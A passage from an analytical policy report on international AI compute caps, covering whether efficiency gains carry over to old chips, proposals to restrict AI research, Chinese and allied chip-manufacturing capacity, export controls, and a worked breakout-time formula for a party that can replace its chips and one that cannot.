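Better training methods mostly carry over to old chips. Epoch AI thinks much of the recent progress may come from better training data, which B can use on any chip. Some newer model designs suit old chips less well. In a mixture-of-experts model, each word passes through only some of the parameters, which saves arithmetic, but the chips still have to hold all of them in memory. Gundlach and colleagues credit this design with halving training computation, but it would be harder to use on chips with little memory.

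Software can also get more work out of the same chip. Programmers write better kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, and better serving software, which shares a chip's time among many users' requests. One kernel, FlashAttention, reduces the time and energy that running a model takes without changing the number of operations. Old chips can benefit from these improvements, but developers usually write for the newest hardware, so B might have to adapt the programs itself.

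Lower-precision arithmetic is harder to bring to old chips, because the chip needs circuits for it. The matrix units in Nvidia's V100 multiply 16-bit numbers. Those in the A100 can also multiply 8-bit integers, the H100 added 8-bit floating-point numbers, and the Blackwell generation added 4-bit ones. Software can't add missing circuits, so a V100 or an H100 can't get the extra speed of the formats introduced after it. An old chip can still store a model's parameters as 4-bit numbers and convert them to 16 bits before multiplying, which saves memory but doesn't make the multiplication itself faster.

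Memory also limits which models B can run. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that the parameters of the top open models take up around one terabyte. Just holding them in memory would take at least 13 H100s (80 gigabytes each) or 32 V100s (32 gigabytes each). This would be a serious obstacle for a small hidden cluster, though only a minor one for a government with 100,000 chips.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates how much software improvements have cut the cost of running a model. It tracks the price of using models that anyone can download, since competition should keep those prices close to cost, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate of this kind, in which software cuts the cost by about 3.2-fold a year for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions.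 B might gain less if part of the saving depends on low-precision circuits or large memories.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation each time they run it. Reasoning models do this by working through a problem at length before they answer. On some tests, they were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation would. Old chips can run reasoning models without special circuits, but longer reasoning uses more memory and more chip-hours. B would have to take those hours from training or from other users, while A could add chips if the agreement allowed it.

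### Whether better methods need large experiments

If researchers can find better methods only by running large experiments, a cap on chips would also slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues provide the main experimental evidence for this. They compared a modern Transformer with the older LSTM design and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. At about 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations they tested together reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9. They extrapolated a total reduction of 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, with 88 percent of it (on a logarithmic scale) coming from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

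Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from developers using more computing power, which increased the gains from a few earlier discoveries. This part of the progress would stop if computing power stopped growing.

Large experiments may also be needed to recognise a good idea. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that cuts the computation needed by a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10^25. A researcher who could run only the smaller test might discard it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of computing power to develop and validate.

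The evidence is suggestive, but Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to a scale about 100,000 times that of the largest LSTM experiments, which used less than 10^17 FLOP. They also left out post-training, when developers refine a model, and did not test better data themselves. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by an effect of scale.

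*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a long-term limit on computing power, researchers might develop methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If A kept experimenting on newer chips, B could also read A's publications or steal its methods, and use whatever worked at B's scale.

AI researchers could in principle keep improving the methods on a fixed stock of chips. In his paper on efficiency and capability, Tadepalli models whether such progress would speed up without any new chips or human researchers. For that to happen, AI systems would have to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and each doubling of cumulative research effort would have to at least double the research a given chip can do. He estimates that work per chip has grown by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale and research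 effort by 0.86. The ratio of the two is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations, although he warns against reading this as a probability. The model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments and training. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, that omission makes runaway progress on B's stock look more likely than it is.

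### The case for restricting research

A cap might slow research without stopping it, so Scher and colleagues want to restrict the research directly. If g is 3, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP when the parties sign would take 10^22 a little over four years later, and sixteen H100s could do that in about a week. To keep the same assurance, inspectors would have to cut the size limit for unmonitored clusters threefold every year, from sixteen H100s to less than one within three years. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

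Progress can also come in jumps that leave no time to adjust the limits. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach outside today's machine learning might need far less computing power and make the limits useless.

The draft would therefore ban or control research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also cover research on spreading a training run across many small sites. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred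 are critical.

They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". The world would lose useful AI capabilities, and a government could abuse the power to track scientists. Since 1946, the United States has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created, but its courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. Enforcement would be weakest against small projects, since a few people with common hardware could work on a new approach unnoticed.

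Barnett agrees that governments would need some restrictions on research if they wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. But he notes that researchers could move to countries that refuse inspection, and that states may not open classified programmes to rivals. If AI systems can do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers would be much less effective, and governments would also have to monitor what existing models do as well as the training of new ones. If a better method spreads, nobody can recall it, so a late restriction would not undo earlier progress.

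An alternative is to limit the chips available for research, as Tadepalli's result suggests. Inspectors can find chips more easily than ideas, and his formula implies a large effect. But inspectors would have to tell research apart from permitted uses, and the limit would do little against methods that work at small scale.

A research ban would also affect A and B differently. Better methods are B's only way to gain effective computing power once it can no longer get chips. If the ban worked, B's effective computing power would fall with every chip that failed, while A could replace its failed chips.

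## Which countries can make replacement chips

No country can make a leading AI chip alone, so none matches Party A exactly. American companies design the best chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of the processors, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. China has companies at every stage from design to packaging, so it doesn't match Party B either. But its chips are years behind, and about a third of those Huawei is making in 2026 use foreign memory.

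### The steps and the machines behind them

Companies such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips and usually have another firm manufacture them. That firm prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers and cuts each wafer into rectangles called dies. Memory makers separately stack thin memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the last step, packaging, a factory mounts the processor dies and the HBM side by side on a silicon base whose fine wires carry data between them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips combine two processor dies with eight stacks of HBM.

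A shortage at any step limits the number of finished chips. Epoch AI tracks advanced wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as critical components. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, supplies the wafers and packaging for most leading designs.

Defects make AI chips harder to produce than smaller chips. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the share of dies without one (the yield) is

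Y = exp(−DA),

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of these chips came out right, the same defect rate would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies usable. Huawei shrank the two processor dies in its newest AI chip from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres each, probably for this reason. In the same example, that change would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent.

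| Step | Leading suppliers | What China has |
|---|---|---|
| Design | United States (Nvidia, Google, AMD) | Huawei, Cambricon and others |
| Processor fabrication | Taiwan (TSMC) | SMIC, with an older process |
| HBM | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung), United States (Micron) | CXMT and XMC, both starting to expand |
| Packaging | Taiwan (TSMC) | JCET, Tongfu and others, with long experience |
| Lithography machines, which print the circuits | Netherlands (ASML) | Older ASML machines |
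| Other factory tools | United States (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA), Japan (Tokyo Electron, DISCO) | Imports, stockpiles and some domestic tools |

Fabrication is the most concentrated of the steps that produce part of the chip itself. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from a company that sells data on Chinese firms, puts Taiwan's share of leading AI-chip fabrication in 2025 at about 90 percent. South Korea had about 6 percent, the United States 3 percent and China 1 percent. All the factories that print the finest circuits depend on ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

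China cannot buy those machines. It can still buy some older ones that use longer-wavelength light, and SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend processors with machines of this type. SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and causes more defects. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites yields below 50 percent at SMIC and 90 percent at TSMC for comparable processes. JP Morgan estimates reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* put the time from bare wafer to packaged chip at about eight months for an Ascend processor and about three months for similar chips at TSMC. A country that relied on SMIC for replacements would therefore have to order them well before its old chips failed, or keep a reserve.

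The machines in chip factories also wear out and need spare parts. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how Chinese companies prepared for a cutoff. CXMT, China's main memory maker, stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on factory equipment that year, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and has set up its own company to copy foreign machines. Suppliers in countries without matching controls can still sell China important parts, such as vacuum chamber components from the Swiss firm VAT. Banning parts as well as whole machines would slowly reduce the output of China's existing factories.

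### American designs, Taiwanese factories

The companies that buy from TSMC can get far more chips than they would need to replace failures at any plausible rate. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, or 23 million H100-equivalents. That would be enough to replace all 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which helps produce the TPUs that Google designs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents.

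The United States could not do this without Taiwan. TSMC has been expanding in Arizona, so the American share of fabrication may have risen since 2025, but there appears to be no public figure for Arizona's output in late 2026. If the share were still 3 percent and applied equally to Nvidia's chips, American factories would make processors for about 700,000 H100-equivalents a year. The United States received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power, or roughly 14 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If 1 percent of these failed each year, American factories could supply the 140,000 replacements needed, but a 9 percent failure rate would require about 1.3 million, more than they could make.

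Even 700,000 could be too high, because a processor made in Arizona still needs advanced packaging and HBM. TSMC does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan. The two largest HBM makers are South Korean, and the third, Micron, is American but makes much of its memory in Asia. If a war or blockade cut off Taiwan, the United States could temporarily be in B's position.

A disruption in the chip supply would also hurt China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China is 2.7 times as exposed to such disruptions as the United States. That estimate covers all chips used throughout the economy, so it does not show which country would lose more AI computing power.

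Treating the United States as A in a treaty therefore requires assuming that other countries will keep supplying it. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan could each interrupt American chip production, even if they had no formal say over the cap.

### What Huawei makes

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips, and Epoch AI's study is the most detailed public estimate of its output. The median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, nearly twice the 2025 figure of 800,000. The 2026 chips would have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei would reach only 6 percent of Nvidia's output.

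Most of the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's total output of computing power comes from the speed of their chips. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip has the computing power of 3.9 H100s, compared with about 0.6 for Huawei's. Huawei's newest model, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Epoch AI arrived at 1.5 million by estimating how much memory Huawei could get from each source. The table adds each group's approximate computing power, calculated from the chips' rated speeds.

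| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The 950PR makes up half of the total. Huawei designed it for the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt, because this takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little movement of data. It would be less useful for writing the answer, when the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory over and over.

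Foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will soon be harder for China to get. The United States announced export controls on HBM on December 2, 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline, out of a total Chinese stockpile of 13 million. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The smuggling estimate is much less certain because it is based on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

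### Output on Chinese memory alone

Epoch AI also models what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM. The model leaves out the 950PR as well as the chips with foreign memory. The gap in computing power between Nvidia's output and Huawei's is then

(gap in usable HBM) × (gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM).

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, CXMT and XMC should be producing far more HBM, which reduces Nvidia's advantage in memory to 11 times. But Nvidia's newer chips increase its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to 9 times, so its output is still about 100 times Huawei's. Huawei would make around 1 million H100-equivalents that year.

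More smuggling would still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of HBM in 2028, an amount Epoch AI calls implausible, it would spend more than $40 billion and reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Even if Nvidia's production had not grown since 2028, it would still make about seven times as much.

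The 2030 scenario is a rough calculation, but it implies that Huawei could produce at least 13 times as much computing power in 2030 as in 2026. If a long agreement left Chinese factories free to expand, China could therefore grow from a weak producer into a substantial one during the agreement, which would also affect when it might want to leave.

### Three to four years behind

Chinese replacements would also perform like older Nvidia chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's in speed until at least 2030. Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Nvidia's B300 can already do about seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic as an Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

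The main cause is the density of transistors, the switches that make up a processor. SMIC fits about 113 million of them into a square millimetre, while TSMC fits 224 million with the process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Without better lithography machines, SMIC probably cannot improve much this decade, so Huawei has to put more silicon into each package. Huawei also plans to stack processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. China can still import many of the tools for this, but the first stacked Ascend is not due until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips about two years earlier.

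Huawei makes up part of the difference by linking more chips together. Nvidia joins 72 chips with its fastest connections, and Huawei plans to join 8,192. Connections between distant chips in such a large group can become congested, and Huawei has not published measurements showing how well the system works.

Huawei's software is another weakness. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. If Huawei chips gradually replaced the Nvidia chips in a stock, its usable computing power might therefore fall further than its rated computing power. But Chinese developers would have a strong reason to improve the software if they could get no other chips.

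### How much more China could make

Patel and colleagues give a much higher estimate of how many chips Chinese factories could make. They estimate that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If there were enough HBM, they think Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, over four times Epoch AI's estimate and about a sixth of Nvidia's output.

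The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the 5 million figure is what SMIC's factories could support if memory were no limit. Patel and colleagues expected only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs with Chinese HBM alone, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. The two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI takes its forecast of CXMT's HBM production from SemiAnalysis.

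Epoch AI gives a higher estimate of Huawei's actual output in 2026 than Patel and colleagues, who thought in September 2025 that Huawei would make fewer than 1 million chips without more foreign HBM. They considered slower kinds of memory but judged them unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei later used such memory in half its chips, which accounts for most of the difference.

Analysts still disagree about how fast China could remove the memory bottleneck. CXMT already made about 250,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month in 2025. Patel and colleagues think China could produce tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of its wafer capacity, once CXMT had the tools to convert its production lines. They also expect Huawei's own factories to add to SMIC's capacity. If they are right, China needs only a few types of machine to raise its output to several times the present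 level.

An agreement's rules on equipment are therefore as important as its rules on chips. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States could preserve the bottleneck by vetoing equipment transfers. Without such a rule, SemiAnalysis's higher figure is the better guide to what China might make several years into a cap.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power made in China, which would put the national total for 2026 at around 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's rival Cambricon aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. But Cambricon depends on the same SMIC factories and scarce memory as Huawei, so some of its growth would reduce Huawei's output.

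### What China has to replace

The number of replacement chips a country needs to make depends on the size of its stock. China has about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, which implies that it had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's work on smuggling gives a similar total. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by then (with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total. Trade records are further evidence of large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

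*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier count, gave China a larger share, with 15 percent of computing power compared with 75 percent for the United States, but it covered only the AI supercomputers in its dataset. The newer estimate starts from customs records and domestic production, so it can also include chips outside known supercomputers.

If a cap froze China's holdings at 2 million H100-equivalents, wear would remove 20,000 a year at a 1 percent rate and 180,000 at 9 percent. Under Epoch AI's assumption that chips last five years on average, about 520,000 would fail in the worst year. Huawei's total output in 2026 exceeds all of these figures. The part of that output that uses Chinese HBM, about 120,000 H100-equivalents, would cover only the losses at 1 percent, but the 1 million that Epoch AI projects for 2028 would cover the worst year.

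China could therefore probably replace the computing power it lost to wear, as long as its factories kept running, but it could not match the newer chips the United States would be installing. A cap that counted chips would be harsher on China, because each failed H100 would be replaced by an Ascend 950 with half the computing power. The failure rates come from Nvidia hardware, so Huawei's chips might fail more or less often.

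Huawei has a data centre in Inner Mongolia built from Chinese-designed chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses company statements and satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts for computing. That is 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Huawei began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, with Ascend 950s in the newest building.

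Horinger is small compared with the largest American sites, but its computing power is more than 5,000 times the draft treaty's threshold for declaring a cluster, which is 16 H100-equivalents.

### Imports as a substitute

A country that makes too few chips can try to buy them, but that supply can end quickly, as China found with the H200, an H100 with more memory.

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, set rules for licensing H200 chip sales to China. Sellers had to certify that the exports would not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity needed for them. The US government also collected a 25 percent tariff on the chips by routing them through the United States. IFP, an American think tank, calculated that China's orders would provide about four times as much computing power as the country could make itself that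 year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly estimated that 3 million H200s would exceed what China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

Few chips arrived at first, partly because the Chinese government restricted imports. *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the American official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that there had been only "minimal exports". By August, the Chinese government was approving imports case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The United States had apparently licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but Beijing required the companies to keep most of them outside the mainland.

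The usual explanation for China's refusal of American chips is that it wants its companies to buy Chinese ones. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) attributes this view to Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told TIME that seeming not to need American chips also helps Beijing in its dealings with Washington. China's refusals are therefore poor evidence of how many chips it needs.

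Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in its third quarter and then stopped, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on November 18. At the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000, $2.4 billion would buy about 77,000 chips, less than a tenth of Huawei's output for the year. Nvidia assumes no revenue from AI chips for data centres in China in its forecast for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

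Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, but a new BIS rule that took effect on November 19 restricts this too. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the rule in a client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. About 760 H100s would reach this limit. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

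Rented chips would be of little use in a breakout, because the host country could disconnect them as soon as it discovered the violation. The same is true of the H200s that Beijing told companies to keep abroad. But chips that a country has already imported keep working after the seller cuts off supplies, so a party that expected a cutoff would have reason to buy early and store spares.

### Three kinds of country

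The United States, Taiwan and South Korea can make replacements for frontier chips if they work together and keep access to Dutch and Japanese machines. None of the three could do it alone at close to the present scale. South Korea probably comes closest to having every stage of manufacturing, since Samsung makes both processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but it too relies on ASML's machines, and it mostly uses foreign chip designs.

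China is the only country that can replace large numbers of chips with weaker ones of its own. For the next few years, these replacements can offset wear much better than obsolescence. China needs memory and spare factory parts to keep making them, so an agreement that cut off either would move it closer to B's position.

Nearly every other country must import its replacement chips. The Netherlands and Japan must too, but their chipmaking machines give them leverage over the producers that other importers lack. Importers also differ in how secure their supply is. The November rule added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American companies operating there. A government in one of these countries could sign a cap expecting to buy replacements, then lose that option if the US government blocked the sales.

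## Calculating breakout time when only one side can replace its chips

The effect of B's lack of replacement chips depends on the computation a breakout requires, the chips each party can use on the first day, and how fast each party's factories can add more. A short formula combines these three quantities.

### The breakout formula

Let N be the work a breakout requires, in H100-equivalent-years. One H100-equivalent-year is the work an H100 does if it runs for a year. Let C be the party's usable stock in H100-equivalents, and p the H100-equivalents its factories add each year after it breaks out. If the factories deliver at a steady rate from the first day, the party has C + pt H100-equivalents after t years. The breakout time T is then the solution of

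C·T + p·T²/2 = N.

The first term is the work done by the chips the party already had. The second is the work done by new chips, which run for only half of the breakout on average because they arrive throughout it. Solving for T gives

T = (√(C² + 2pN) − C) / p,

or simply T = N/C if the party has no factories.

N is the hardest input to estimate, because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, and N has to include experiments and failed runs. As an illustration, suppose the forbidden capability takes 10^28 FLOP, ten thousand times the training ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. An H100 has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Assume that training achieves 40 percent of the rated speed (its utilization), since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A year has about 3.156 × 10^7 seconds, so

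N = 10^28 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 3.156 × 10^7) ≈ 792,000 H100-equivalent-years.

If A and B each have 1 million H100-equivalents when they sign, and neither can make more, each needs 0.792 years, or 289 days.

### A and B after five years

If B loses 2 percent of its chips a year, a rate near the low end of the evidence, it has 905,000 left after five years and needs 320 days to break out. Further failures during the breakout add only about three days.

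A's position depends on the cap. If the cap counts chips, A can replace a fifth of its stock each year, one for one, starting with any chips that have failed. Assume that the speed of new chips rises by 35 percent a year. The first batch is then 1.35 times as fast as an H100 and the fifth is 4.48 times as fast. After five years A still has a million chips, but their combined speed in millions of H100-equivalents is

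0.2 × (1.35 + 1.35² + 1.35³ + 1.35⁴ + 1.35⁵) ≈ 2.69.

A therefore needs 108 days, about a third of B's time. The assumed 35 percent is slightly below the roughly 40 percent a year that Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's chips imply for 2022 to 2026.

If the cap counts performance, A has to retire old chips as faster ones arrive, and its stock stays at 1 million H100-equivalents. Without new production, its breakout time would still be 289 days. But A has factories, and replacing a fifth of its computing power each year takes only 200,000 H100-equivalents of production. If the factories could make 5 million a year, most of their capacity would be idle or making other kinds of chip until A broke out. Using all of that capacity would cut A's breakout time to 145 days.

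| After five years | Stock (million H100-equivalents) | Production after breakout (million a year) | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, frozen stock | 0.90 | 0 | 320 days |
| A, cap on chip count | 2.69 | 0 | 108 days |
| A, cap on chip count | 2.69 | 5 | 88 days |
| A, cap on performance | 1.00 | 0 | 289 days |
| A, cap on performance | 1.00 | 5 | 145 days |

Most of the breakout gap comes from A's gains, because wear adds only a month to B's breakout time. Either cap still leaves A with far less computing power than it could have had without one. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* finds that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by almost 400, while the computing power of A's stock would grow 2.7-fold under the cap on chip count.

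At the end of 2025, the United States actually had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents and China roughly 2 million. With those stocks, the United States would need 21 days to perform the same 10^28 FLOP, and China would need 145 days. That difference in starting stocks is larger than any difference that five years of replacement produces in the example.

### Better methods shrink both times

If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the work required falls from N to N/gᵗ after t years. If the agreement restricts research enough to hold g to 1.2, the work required falls by a factor of 2.5 over five years, to 318,000 H100-equivalent-years. If g is 3, the usual estimate for pre-training, it falls by a factor of 243, to 3,260.

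| After five years | Methods improve 1.2-fold a year | Methods improve 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| B, frozen stock | 129 days | 32 hours |
| A, cap on chip count, no new production | 43 days | 11 hours |
| A, cap on performance, 5 million a year | 76 days | 28 hours |

At the faster rate, A still finishes in a third of B's time under a cap on chip count, but the gap shrinks from seven months to 21 hours. Suppose the other parties need 60 days to detect a breakout and respond to it. With no progress in methods, they have time to stop either A or B. If methods improve 1.2-fold a year, they still have time to stop B, but not A if the cap is on chip count. If methods improve threefold a year, they can't stop either one in time, so it matters little which would finish first.

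B's own breakout time falls below 60 days about a year and a half after signing if g is 3, and after nearly ten years if g is 1.2. These figures assume that B gets every improvement and can use it on old chips, which is doubtful for some improvements.

Fast progress also makes small hidden clusters dangerous. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, would take 79 years to do the original 10^28 FLOP. After five years of gains, it would take 32 years if the annual gain were 1.2-fold, but only four months if it were threefold. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the size of task below which a policy stops working. They argue that the search for hidden facilities reaches this point first, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check. Inspection of declared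 sites keeps working longer, since inspectors monitor every chip there, however few a violation would require.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing N, the utilization or the assumed speed of an H100 changes every breakout time. But without new production, the ratio between A's time and B's stays the same, because T is then N/C for both. Under a cap on chip count, A breaks out 3.0 times as fast as B whether the task takes 10^27 or 10^29 FLOP.

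A's factories give it little advantage in a short breakout but a very large one in a long breakout. B's time grows in proportion to the size of the task, N, while the time of a party that relies mainly on new chips grows roughly with the square root of N. For 10^27 FLOP, B needs 32 days, and A, under a performance cap and with its factories running, needs 25. For 10^29 FLOP, B needs 8.8 years and A needs 1.6.

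B's failure rate matters less, at least over five years. B would need 304 days if 1 percent of its chips failed each year, and 454 days if 9 percent did. If half its chips had failed, as in the model with a mean life of five years, it would need 579 days. If B instead needed 20 percent more chips as spares, as in the Delta simulation with slow repairs, its breakout time would rise from 320 days to 384.

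Under a cap on chip count, A's breakout time depends heavily on how quickly new chips improve. A would need 162 days if chip speed rose by 20 percent a year instead of 35 percent, and 73 days if it rose by 50 percent.

### Waiting for new chips

The formula assumes that new chips arrive from the first day, but a factory needs months to turn a bare wafer into a finished chip. If the delay is d, the work equation becomes

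C·T + p·(T − d)²/2 = N,

for any T longer than d. A party that can finish with its existing chips before the first new ones arrive gets nothing from its factories.

JP Morgan estimates the delay at about three months for TSMC chips and eight for Huawei's Ascend. In its model, Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished Ascend. The table applies these delays to a party that starts with 1 million H100-equivalents and would need 289 days to break out without new production.

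| Yearly production after breakout | No delay | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 million (Huawei's 2026 output) | 227 days | 256 days | 272 days | 287 days |
| 5 million (the example) | 145 days | 203 days | 238 days | 280 days |
| 23 million (Nvidia's 2026 output) | 81 days | 156 days | 204 days | 269 days |

With an eight-month delivery delay, even Nvidia's entire output would shorten the breakout by only 20 days. Assuming instant delivery therefore greatly overstates the danger from A's factories in a breakout of less than a year. A delay of a few months matters much less in a breakout that takes several years.

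Restarting an idle factory would take even longer, because A would have to bring back staff and order materials. But A could prepare by keeping its factories busy with phone processors, or by storing processor dies and memory stacks separately and packaging them after breaking out. With stored parts, the delay would cover only packaging and installation. Inspectors who counted only finished chips would miss these parts.

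New chips also need data centres to run in. In the 145-day breakout, A's factories would add about 2 million H100-equivalents, which would draw 1.4 gigawatts if they were no more efficient than H100s. If building a data centre for them took four months, the fastest construction time that Finke cites, A would need 221 days. If it took twelve months, A would finish the breakout with its original stock before the new chips could run. A performance cap could shorten this delay, because A would have replaced old chips with more efficient ones and might have spare power and floor space at its existing sites.

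### Limits on a single training run

The shortest times in the example are also unrealistic because extra chips can shorten a training run only so far. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, combine their results and update the model before starting the next batch. More chips allow larger batches, which reduce the number of updates needed, but beyond a certain size the extra data in each batch adds little. If a run needed a million updates and each took at least five seconds, it would last at least 58 days however many chips the party had.

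A floor of 58 days would not affect the 320 and 108 days that B and A need when methods don't improve. If methods improve threefold each year, the floor would raise both parties' times from hours to 58 days, making them equal. Better methods might also reduce the number of updates, so the floor could fall over time. Work that parties can split into independent pieces, such as generating training data or running many copies of a model, has no such floor.

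A's mix of old and new chips can also slow it down, a problem B doesn't have. After five years under a cap on chip count, A has five generations of chips, and the fastest are more than three times as fast as the slowest. If engineers gave every chip an equal share of each batch, the fast chips would wait for the slow ones. Together, the million chips would then be only as fast as a million of the oldest, and A would need 214 days instead of 108. Leaving out the two oldest generations would cut this to 196 days. Engineers can avoid most of the delay by giving faster chips more of the work or by using older ones for separate tasks, so A's real time probably lies between 108 and 196 days.

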